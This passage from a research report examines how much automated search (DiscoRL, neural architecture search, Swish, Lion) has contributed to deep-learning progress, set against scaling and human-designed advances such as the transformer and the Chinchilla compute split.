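The best result for a learned rule comes from DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). A designer normally decides what a reinforcement learning agent should predict as it learns, such as the value Q in DQN. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 forerunner of DiscoRL, had already made this choice part of what the system learns.

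A DiscoRL agent outputs probabilities for its actions and a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for both the probabilities and the numbers. Training then adjusts the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets. The meta-network starts out random, so the agent learns nothing from its targets at first.

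In the outer loop, many agents learn in parallel, each in its own game, under the same meta-network. The system measures how well they perform and differentiates back through their updates to work out how to change the meta-network. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small-scale reconstruction of the procedure, reports that each agent in the original work ran for 20 to 200 million steps before a fresh one replaced it. Oh and colleagues found that the unlabelled numbers had come to carry information about large rewards ahead and how varied the agent's future choices would be. After discovery, they froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents from scratch.

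Oh and colleagues produced two versions of DiscoRL. Disco57 was discovered on 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on them, ahead of earlier hand-designed rules, according to the blogger davidlxu's *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Because the rule was discovered on these same games, results on unfamiliar games are better evidence. Disco57 transferred to ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, to the survival game Crafter and to the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, discovered on the Atari games plus ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional environments, was stronger still. Discovering it took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. Oh and colleagues describe DiscoRL's overall benchmark performance as better than or competitive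 with the state of the art.

Outside tests of Disco103 have given mixed results. Gaspard trained small agents for 4 million steps on six tasks, and the decade-old DQN beat Disco103 on four of them. On a simulated moon landing, DQN averaged 188 points and Disco103 94. Disco103 won on the Atari games Qbert (874 to 409) and Seaquest. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compares Disco103 on cooperative tasks with MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams. MAPPO was ahead in short navigation runs, but Disco103 overtook it after about a million steps. In a cooking game, Disco103 agents earned 9.96 points with unfamiliar partners and MAPPO agents earned 2.99, although MAPPO agents scored highly with the partners they had trained with.

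Neither test comes close to the published setting, in which agents learned from images over 200 million steps, but they show that the advantage does not automatically carry over to small agents and short runs. VeLO's history is a good reason to test the Atari result independently at full scale before treating it as settled.

### Why reinforcement learning was different

The most likely explanation is that hand-designed rules left more room for improvement in reinforcement learning. In supervised training, the objective is given, and an optimizer only has to reach a low loss efficiently. In reinforcement learning, people also have to decide what an agent should predict and how to turn delayed rewards into targets. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* notes that researchers have often adapted methods from other kinds of learning, and that these methods do not suit reinforcement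 learning well. DiscoRL replaces only these choices. In Gaspard's runs, Adam still turned the targets into weight changes, so the learned rule did not have to compete with Adam as an optimizer.

DiscoRL's rule may also transfer to larger models more easily than VeLO's. VeLO's rule works on individual weights, whose gradients can behave differently in much larger models, whereas DiscoRL's works on action probabilities and predictions, which have the same form whatever the agent's size. This is conjecture, but it fits Oh and colleagues' finding that their rule also works for agents with many more parameters than those used to discover it.

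In a *Nature* commentary, the AI researcher Lehman (2025) attributes the result to a well-chosen search space, broad enough to contain new algorithms and smooth enough for small steps to find them. That space excludes radically different ideas of reinforcement learning, and he thinks widening it would take new human insights. He adds that the system still needs a source of rewards, and that designing good ones for complex real tasks is an unsolved problem. In his view, the result does not put AI "at the precipice" of improving itself without human guidance.

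No frontier developer is publicly known to train its main models with a meta-learned rule. This is weak evidence by itself, because these companies disclose little about their training methods, but researchers in the field report much the same. Huang and colleagues write that hand-designed optimizers still dominate in practice, and Moudgil and colleagues only hope that learned ones will eventually be good enough for training large general-purpose models. Muon has spread faster. Within about a year of its release, the developers of the Kimi language models had published their own variant for large-scale training.

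## Why did neural architecture search lose its place when scaling took over?

In neural architecture search (NAS), a program searches over the structure of a network, and the rest of the training method stays as people wrote it. For a few years after 2016, NAS was the most prominent kind of automated algorithm search, and its networks set accuracy records in image classification. But developers of large language models settled on a hand-designed architecture, the transformer, and put their compute into making it bigger. NAS lost its place partly because people had narrowed its search spaces so much that a random candidate did almost as well as a carefully chosen one.

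### How a controller designs a network

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes an architecture as a string of choices. For each layer of an image network, a controller, which is a small LSTM, picks the height, width and number of filters, each from four options. That makes 64 possible layers, and 15 such layers can form about 10²⁷ networks, not counting the extra connections that skip over layers. For each choice, the controller gives every option a probability, samples one option accordingly, and takes the result as input for the next choice.

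The system then builds the network, trains it for 50 passes through CIFAR-10 and measures its accuracy on 5,000 pictures held back from training. The reward is the cube of this accuracy, which magnifies differences between good networks. An improvement from 90% to 95% raises the reward from 0.73 to 0.86. The controller's weights then change to make the same choices more likely if the network did better than the recent average, and less likely if it did worse. Neural Optimizer Search applied the same method to update rules a year later.

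Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives its length as 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks, or half as much. The best network from the search had an error of 4.47%, and the researchers had fixed the positions of two of its layers. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. The best hand-designed network in their comparison had an error of 3.46%.

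Matching skilled designers was still striking for a system that initially weighted all its options equally. The result drew wide media coverage and, according to the 2023 survey, started the modern revival of the field.

### From 22,400 GPU-days to five

Running the same search on large photographs would have taken far more compute. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues therefore searched on CIFAR-10 for a small module, called a cell, and stacked copies of it into a network for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The controller assembled each cell from five blocks. For each block, it picked two earlier outputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The researchers decided how to stack the cells and chose the 13 available operations because they were common in published networks. The search ran for four days on 500 GPUs.

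The resulting network, NASNet, classified 82.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly. It beat the best published hand-designed network by 1.2 points with 28% less computation, and matched the best unpublished result. In 2018, Real and other Google researchers produced AmoebaNet by running regularized evolution, the method they later used for AutoML-Zero, in NASNet's search space. A large version of AmoebaNet reached 83.9%. EfficientNet (2019) combined a small network found by search with a hand-written rule for enlarging it and reached 84.3%.

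Even in these peak years, training techniques could matter more than structure. On CIFAR-10, the largest NASNet had an error of 2.40%, compared with 2.56% for Shake-Shake, its strongest hand-designed rival. Both networks were trained with cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training picture. Without cutout, Shake-Shake was ahead, with an error of 2.86% compared with 2.97% for NASNet, according to figures listed by Zoph and colleagues.

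Most of the compute in these searches went into training networks that nobody used again. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which reuses trained weights by building one large network that contains every candidate as a part. For example, if a layer can apply either a 3-by-3 or a 5-by-5 filter, the large network stores weights for both, and all candidates with the 3-by-3 filter in that position use and update the same weights.

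ENAS alternates between two phases. It first trains the shared weights for one pass through the data, using candidates that the controller draws. It then holds these weights fixed and trains the controller, scoring each new candidate with the weights it inherits. Only the final choice gets a full training run. One search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU, which is less than a thousandth of the GPU time the earlier method used. It found a network with 2.89% error, compared with 2.65% for a small NASNet.

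DARTS, also from 2018, replaced the controller with gradient descent. At each connection, it applies every available operation and adds the outputs in adjustable proportions, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Gradient descent adjusts these proportions along with the ordinary weights, and when the search ends, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest proportion. It reached 2.76% error after about five GPU-days, compared with 22,400 for the first search.

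### Random architectures did almost as well

Searches that used little compute were also easier for other researchers to check. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested how well a search performs when it picks architectures at random but allocates its compute sensibly. Earlier comparisons with random search had been weak. The ENAS paper trained a single random architecture, and the DARTS paper tried 24 on CIFAR-10.

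Li and Talwalkar's first version trains each random architecture for one pass through the data, keeps the best quarter, trains those for four times as long, and repeats. It examined more than 700 architectures in nine GPU-days. The second version uses shared weights, as ENAS does, but trains them using randomly sampled architectures. The table gives average errors on CIFAR-10 for networks with 2 to 5 million weights.

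| Method | How it picks architectures | GPU-days | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| NASNet | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | Gradient descent | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with shared weights | At random | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search, stopping weak candidates early | At random | 9 | 3.03% |
| The DARTS team's own random search | At random | 4 | 3.29% |

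DARTS's lead over random search shrank from about half a point to 0.07 points. On Penn Treebank, a small language-modelling dataset, random search with shared weights beat the DARTS rerun, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.9. (Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better.) A repeat with different random seeds gave 56.5, which suggests that much of the ranking was luck. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent NAS papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

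Random sampling, a term from *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019), means drawing one architecture at random and keeping it, whereas random search picks the best of many. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared random sampling with three well-known search methods in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, using ten random seeds for each. On Penn Treebank, random sampling averaged a perplexity of 60.1, slightly worse than ENAS (59.9) but better than DARTS (60.6) and NAO (62.0). On CIFAR-10, all three searches beat random sampling by less than half a percentage point.

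Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) ran the broadest test, reported in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*. They tried eight search methods on five image datasets. For each pairing of method and dataset, they trained eight architectures found by the search and eight random ones from the same search space, all in the same way. In 13 of the 40 pairings, the searched architectures were worse on average than the random ones. Only one method, PDARTS, beat the random architectures on average on all five datasets.

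Yang and colleagues then investigated why published accuracies were so high. They trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. When they replaced the operations in the space with cruder ones, typical accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Random architectures gained over three points, however, when the researchers switched from a basic training recipe to one with longer training, wider layers and techniques such as cutout. The largest gain from any search on this dataset was 0.69 points.

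Similarly, an ordinary LSTM trained with a better method for preventing memorization had already outperformed Zoph and Le's language model, which used a recurrent cell found by search. In Li and Talwalkar's comparison, the LSTM has a perplexity of 57.3, while the searched model, which is about the same size, has 64.0 (lower is better).

*NASTransfer* (2020) found that the result on CIFAR-10, a small dataset, did not fully carry over to ImageNet. The extra training techniques helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but made almost no difference on ImageNet, where the choice of search method and search dataset mattered more. Networks that DARTS found by searching on CIFAR-10 averaged 71.3% on ImageNet, compared with 63.4% for those it found on CIFAR-100. This shows that architectures can differ a lot in performance on a harder task, but also that the search was unreliable, because the outcome depended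 so heavily on which small dataset the researchers used.

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), co-written by Barret Zoph, who had started the NAS revival, supplied stronger evidence on ImageNet. Better training alone raised the accuracy of a 200-layer version of ResNet, a hand-designed network from 2015, from 79.0% to 82.2%. Two small hand-designed changes to the architecture brought it to 83.4%. The improved ResNets were about as accurate as the EfficientNets, the most successful searched networks, and trained 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's TPU chips, so the EfficientNets lost much of their practical advantage. EfficientNet's search had favored networks with few arithmetic operations, but the number of operations does not translate directly into time on a given chip.

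### Explanations for the decline

NAS lost its influence on the largest and most capable models, but researchers kept publishing on it throughout this period. *Automated Deep Learning* (Dong, Kedziora and colleagues, 2021) called the wider field a "hot topic", and the 2023 survey has the subtitle "Insights from 1000 Papers". Work continues in 2026 with papers such as *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, which still describes random search as a strong baseline.

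The random baselines suggest that search had little room to improve results. If all the architectures in a space score within 1.4 points of one another, even a perfect search can gain little over a random choice. Scores were also approaching the benchmarks' upper limits, as Dong and colleagues observed of deep learning generally. A model with 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 can gain at most three more points from all improvements combined.

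Some search spaces left more room for improvement. NASBench-101 is a collection of about 423,000 small image networks whose accuracies researchers have already measured, so they know which is best. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that the best of 2,000 random networks from this collection averages 93.66% accuracy, about half a point below the 94.18% of a perfect search. Yu and colleagues estimated that ENAS had a 7% chance of beating random search with the same budget. When they scored its candidates by their measured accuracies instead of with shared weights, the chance rose to 90%. Some of the poor results therefore came from inaccurate scores rather than from the search method. *To Share or Not To Share*, a 2020 study on the same collection, likewise found that weight sharing "only rarely" gave a significant benefit over random search.

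Scaling offered a better use for the compute. Zoph and Le's experiment suggests this, since adding filters by hand lowered the error by 0.82 points, which closed most of the gap between the controller's network and the best hand-designed one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a transformer's performance depends strongly on its size, the amount of data and the compute, and only weakly on its shape (such as its depth relative to its width), which is what a simple architecture search would vary.

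Large models also make a full search impractical. If a developer tests 12,800 candidates, as Zoph and Le did, and each test uses 1% of the compute of the final training run, the search uses 128 times as much compute as the final run. That is tolerable for a network that trains in a day on one GPU, but not for a language model that occupies thousands of chips for months.

This argument is incomplete because a developer can search with tiny models and enlarge the winner, as EfficientNet did. Compute explains the decline only if the gains found on small models are too slight, or too unreliable at full size, to be worth having. The ResNet result suggests that the gains were slight, at least for images.

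The spread of the transformer probably made the decline of neural architecture search last. People designed the transformer in 2017 for translation, and within a few years it was the usual choice for language and a leading one for images. Once most developers use one architecture, they write software for it, tune chips to it and share trained models built on it. A new architecture then has to be better by enough to outweigh these advantages. Google researchers used evolutionary search to look for a better transformer, which produced the Evolved Transformer in 2019, but developers of large models mostly stayed with versions of the original. The transformer became the default partly because it responded so well to scale, so this explanation is hard to separate from scaling.

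Some of NAS also became ordinary engineering. Dong and colleagues describe automated search across the whole deep learning workflow, including the choice of training data, training settings and hardware, with architecture as one stage among several. On this account, the methods stayed in use after researchers stopped presenting them as a way to replace human designers. That is true of the uses below, but the lack of room for improvement and the returns from scale seem to me to explain more about why NAS left the centre of the field.

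### Searching for cheaper versions of trained models

Since 2024, developers have mainly used architecture search to make language models cheaper to run. They start from a model that already works, so they do not have to train each candidate from scratch.

*Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method from the chip company NVIDIA. For each layer of a trained model, the researchers prepare several replacements that need less computation, for example one with a narrower network inside it, and train each to imitate the original layer's output. They then estimate how much each replacement harms the whole model and measure the time and memory it saves. A standard optimization program picks the combination with the least estimated harm that stays within given limits on time and memory, and a short period of further training helps the new layers work together.

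Puzzle saves compute by testing replacements for each layer separately. A model with 80 layers and 50 possible replacements for each has about 10¹³⁶ possible variants, but only 4,000 replacements need to be trained. Bercovich and colleagues used Puzzle to reduce a Llama model from 70 billion parameters to 51 billion. The smaller model ran 2.17 times as fast and kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. NVIDIA used the method again in 2025 for larger models in its Nemotron series.

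*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents PostNAS, another NVIDIA method, which changes more of the architecture. It concentrates on attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different places in a text. Attention requires a lot of computation when the text is long. PostNAS finds the few layers where full attention matters most and replaces it elsewhere with an operation that needs less computation, keeping most of the other trained weights fixed. The researchers report accuracy comparable to that of leading small models and text generation up to 53.6 times as fast, with the largest speedups on very long texts. People designed the new attention block after comparing existing ones. Two of the researchers, Han Cai and Song Han, had worked on ProxylessNAS, an architecture search for image networks, in 2018.

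*STAR* (Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues, 2024), from the start-up Liquid AI, searches a wider space of architectures by encoding them as strings of numbers and evolving the strings. The search can combine attention, convolutions and recurrent layers in many arrangements. Some of the evolved language models perform about as well as a transformer but need far less memory to generate text. The experiments used small models, and people still supplied the set of components.

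All three projects have an objective with plenty of room for improvement. In the early image searches, researchers competed for tenths of a percentage point of accuracy. But a search for greater speed or lower memory use can produce a twofold gain, because the original model's designers were not optimizing for a particular chip or text length.

### Narrow and wide search spaces

These results are strong evidence about spaces like that of DARTS, where people had already excluded most bad candidates, but much weaker evidence about wide spaces, because search has more to gain when people have done less to design the space. In Zoph and Le's original space, which had no ready-made arrangement of cells, reinforcement learning clearly beat random search on Penn Treebank. Zoph and colleagues found a smaller gap between the two methods in the NASNet space and took this as a sign that the space was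 well constructed.

A wide search space leaves more to discover, but most of the candidates in it are useless. Good programs were extremely rare in AutoML-Zero's space, whereas a random architecture from the DARTS space is almost always good. Wide searches therefore need either tests that take very little compute or much better guesses about what to try. NAS researchers mostly avoided this problem by narrowing the space.

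The random baselines also imply that NAS had little room for recursive improvement. Zoph and Le's controller was an LSTM, and their search found a recurrent cell that outperformed the LSTM, so they could have built the next controller from that cell. But where random proposals do almost as well as a trained controller's, a better controller can add almost nothing. An improved searcher can speed up later rounds only when the choice of candidates is the bottleneck, which was not the case in these spaces.

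## How much of deep learning's progress came from automated search?

Published measurements suggest that automated search contributed at most a small share of deep learning's progress. In the best-known study of image classification, a network found by NAS set the final efficiency record, but it accounts for at most about 15% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. In pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns to predict text from a large dataset, researchers have separately measured only one component with a part found by search, and it accounts for less than 2% of the gain. Two ideas that people developed account for most of the rest.

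### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express such comparisons as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some accuracy and a new one needs 25, the gain is 4. Successive gains multiply, so two gains of 10 make a total gain of 100. The shares below are calculated on a logarithmic scale, where gains add, so each of those two improvements would get half the credit.

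The measure leaves out the compute used to find the improvement, including the 3,000 chip-days of search that produced Lion and the compute human designers used on failed experiments.

### Image classification with and without search

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated the compute that a series of image networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom. For each network, they multiplied the arithmetic per picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes through the data. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

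| Network | Designed by | Passes through the data | Billion operations per picture | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | People | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | People | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | People | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | People | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | Search | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The last row is the small searched network that was scaled up to make the larger EfficientNets. Without it, the best result would be ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain. The searched network added a further factor of 1.8, which is about 15% of the total gain on a log scale, or roughly 14 months of progress at the measured pace.

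Even this factor of 1.8 may not come from the search. EfficientNet-b0 does nearly three times as much arithmetic per picture as ShuffleNet v2, but needs less training computation overall because it makes a fifth as many passes through the data. The number of passes depends on the training recipe as well as the network. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden drops, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. They trained ShuffleNet themselves with a standard recipe but took EfficientNet's figures from its developers, who used their own recipe, and that difference could easily account for a factor of 1.8.

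However, AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, and EfficientNet may have had a larger lead at higher accuracies. It matched the accuracy of the hand-designed ResNet-50 with a tenth of the compute. But that comparison spans four years of progress, and the study gives no figure for a newer hand-designed network at that accuracy.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Instead of retraining networks, they used published results to fit an equation that predicts accuracy from compute, data and year of publication. They excluded every network that involved neural architecture search (NAS) because they expected these to scale differently. Hand-designed networks were therefore enough to produce this pace, although some may have borrowed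 parts from networks found by search.

The difference between the two studies' rates does not measure the contribution of search, because the studies use different methods and the estimated rate depends heavily on the chosen accuracy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, the halving time is 7.7 months for a target accuracy of 60% and less than a month for 88%.

### Language models

The same statistical approach gives a similar pace for language. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). Their extrapolation from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain in compute efficiency of about 22,000-fold, but they warn that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

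This method cannot measure how much search contributed. The equation treats each passing year as equivalent to a fixed percentage increase in the size of the model and its dataset, so its estimate combines the effects of everything that changed, from better data to new architectures. Ho and colleagues did estimate the transformer's contribution separately and found a gain of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, but they write that experiments are better suited to measuring specific innovations.

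In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct total algorithmic progress from the contributions of individual changes. They first ran ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each, they replaced one component with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss (its error in predicting text).

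Most of the gains were smaller than a factor of 2. The AdamW optimizer improved on plain gradient descent by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave a gain of 1.44. SwiGLU, a type of layer with a component found by automated search, gave 1.17. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, they measured a difference of only 1.33.

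They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to see whether the transformer's advantage depends on scale. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest falls in proportion to C^−0.067 for an LSTM and C^−0.093 for a modern transformer, where C is training compute. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 14% of the avoidable loss from the LSTM and 19% from the transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A transformer without the four later changes had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so those changes help about equally at any size.

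### The attribution

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they reconstruct a gain over the LSTM of

3,360 ≈ 352 × 3.7 × 2.6

The 352 comes from the move to transformers, which people designed. The 3.7 comes from a correction, also made by people, to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow equally, and they trained a model called Chinchilla on that principle.

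On a log scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the Chinchilla correction for 16%. Everything else in the reconstruction accounts for the remaining 12%, a factor of 2.6.

Search can't account for much of the 2.6 either. The reconstruction includes a gain of 2, taken from the literature, for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. People designed these too. Multiplied by the 1.33 for the changes since 2017, this gives 2.7, slightly more than the full 2.6. The searched component is part of the 1.33. If SwiGLU gets full credit for its separately measured gain of 1.17, it accounts for 1.9% of the total. If its gain shrinks in proportion to the others, so that the four multiply to 1.33, it accounts for about 0.4%.

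The total is far less certain than this split. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter, holding the measured loss fixed at the small end of the curve, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. If the remainder stayed at 2.6, its share would be 15% at the low end and 9% at the high end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total of 6,930 from the same research, again with a scale-independent factor of 2.6, which makes the remainder's share 11%.

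If we accept Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 and credit search with everything that the transformer and Chinchilla do not explain, search would account for a factor of 17, or 28% of the gain on a log scale. This is an upper bound and a poor estimate, because the 17 also includes the gains from mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into pieces. The 22,000 may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency could reduce it about tenfold.

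This evidence covers only pre-training, not fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or the reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. The experiments used networks of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation extends to tens of thousands of times as much compute. Researchers have also tuned large LSTMs much less than large transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The reconstruction includes innovations only up to 2023, before search guided by language models had had much time to contribute.

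### Gains that appear only at scale

The largest gain in the reconstruction, from LSTMs to transformers, would have looked modest in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues point out that important innovations are therefore hard to recognise before someone commits a lot of compute. This is a particular problem for automated search, which usually uses small models as proxies. Such a search could have found that the transformer beat the LSTM without any sign that the difference would grow into the hundreds.

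*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large models because they were busy making models larger. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have found methods that make better use of small runs, and an AI system improving itself on fixed compute might do the same. We can't rule this out from the historical record, since compute grew throughout the period. The fact that past gains depended on scale is therefore weaker evidence about future searches than it first appears.

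### Swish

The most widely used product of automated search in language models is probably Swish, an activation function. Such a function transforms a unit's total input before the unit passes it on. The usual choice was ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) reports an automated search at Google whose best result was

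Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx)

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With β = 1, Swish turns 2 into 1.76 and −4 into −0.07, so it behaves like a ReLU with a smooth bend.

People also designed a version of Swish by hand, independently of the automated search that found it. The 2021 overview *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search, but credits the version with β = 1 to Stefan Elfwing and colleagues. Another hand-designed function, GeLU, has almost the same shape and dates from 2016.

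Swish reached language models as part of SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). A SwiGLU layer computes two weighted sums of its input, applies Swish to one of them, called the gate, and multiplies the result by the other. If the other sum is 3, the output is 5.3 when the gate sum is 2 and −0.2, close to zero, when it is −4. The gating came from earlier work by Yann Dauphin and colleagues. Shazeer did not explain why his layers worked and credited "divine benevolence".

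*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compares transformers that each have 223 million parameters but use different activation functions, which lets us separate the effect of the gate from that of Swish.

| Activation | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.865 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.865 |
| GeLU, no gate | 1.863 |
| ReLU with a gate | 1.832 |
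| GeLU with a gate (GeGLU) | 1.807 |
| Swish with a gate (SwiGLU) | 1.806 |

Swish by itself gave no improvement. Adding a gate to ReLU gave more than half of SwiGLU's improvement, and replacing ReLU with a smoother function gave the rest. GeLU worked as well as Swish for this purpose, to within 0.001. In the same comparison, the Evolved Transformer finished with a loss of 1.890, worse than the standard transformer, though it used about 13% less arithmetic.

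Developers' choices fit these results. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) describes SwiGLU as the most widely used variant in recent models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), a study of how to recover the weights of such layers from their outputs, reports that Alibaba's dense Qwen3 models use SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma and a small version of its older T5 use GeGLU. Google evidently does not need Swish. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the architectures of their frontier models, so outsiders cannot check which variant those models use.

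### Squared ReLU and Lion

Squared ReLU is a better example of a contribution from search. It squares positive inputs and turns negative ones into 0. *Primer* (2021) describes a search for more efficient transformers. The resulting model matched a standard transformer's quality on the search task with less than half the compute. When the researchers tested its changes separately, squaring the ReLU was one of the two that helped most reliably. NVIDIA used squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models in 2024, but SwiGLU and GeGLU remained more common elsewhere.

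Even if Primer's whole saving carried over to the largest models, it would amount to about one doubling of efficiency, compared with nearly twelve in the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain. Squared ReLU accounts for only part of that saving, and a model usually uses either it or gated layers because both occupy the same place in the network.

Google put Lion into its system for predicting clicks on search ads, and MosaicML trained its open language model MPT-7B with it in 2023, partly to save memory. But Lion did not displace AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) still describes Adam-style optimizers as the most common in language-model pre-training, and the two alternatives it examines, Muon and SOAP, are hand-designed.

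Independent benchmarks have also lowered expectations for new optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 of them and found speedups very different from those their developers had reported. SOAP was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, compared with a claimed 1.4. The fastest optimizers treated each matrix of weights as a whole, as Muon and SOAP do, whereas Lion handles every weight separately. Even Muon leaves some parts of the network, including the output layer, to AdamW, according to *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). Lion has therefore probably contributed almost nothing to progress in language-model pre-training, whatever it saved elsewhere.

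### What "share" can mean

One way to measure search's share of progress is by how much the components it found contribute, which ablations can estimate roughly. For SwiGLU, the estimate is 0.4% to 1.9% of the reconstructed gain. This overstates search's contribution, because most of SwiGLU's benefit comes from the gate, which search did not find.

A reader may instead want to know what the field would have lost without the searches. This question matters more for recursive self-improvement, which requires machines to produce advances that would otherwise have come later or not at all. It is harder to answer, but a good substitute limits how large the loss could have been. Without Swish, developers would have used GeLU and lost almost nothing. Without EfficientNet, image classification would have been at most about 14 months behind on the AlexNet measure. Squared ReLU has no such clear substitute,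 so the loss without it is harder to bound.

In a broader sense, search includes routine hyperparameter tuning, in which a program tries many values for settings such as the learning rate and keeps the best. Nearly every model in these studies depends on tuning. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes for each architecture in their scaling experiments, then fitted a curve to predict the best rate at other sizes. Tuning can also change how valuable other inventions appear. Gundlach and colleagues cite work in which plain gradient descent, long considered much worse than Adam for transformers, came close to it with the right settings. Nobody can estimate tuning's total contribution from the historical data, because researchers rarely publish an untuned model for comparison. Tuning may well have contributed more than all the searches for new algorithms combined.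 But it adjusts a method that someone has already designed, and it has been part of human research all along.

These estimates exclude searches that companies run but do not publish, although Google has disclosed that AlphaEvolve slightly shortened the training of its Gemini models. There is certainly room for hidden gains. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Over that period, progress shared across the field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the most efficient developer used compute about 60 times as effectively as a typical small one. Among models from the same company, compute efficiency also differed by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Better data, fine-tuning, training on the outputs of stronger models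 and good engineering could explain these differences without any automated search. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to the amount of training compute, so an undisclosed search would have had to contribute to the remainder or help companies use that compute.

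## What does more compute buy in a search for learning algorithms?

Extra compute lets a search test more candidates, or test each one more thoroughly. When every candidate is an independent guess, the best result usually improves more slowly as the number of tests grows, and many published measurements show this slowdown. A search that builds on its earlier winners can delay the slowdown, sometimes for a long time. But larger AI models also need larger tests, so ten times the compute may not allow any more tests.

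### The best of N guesses

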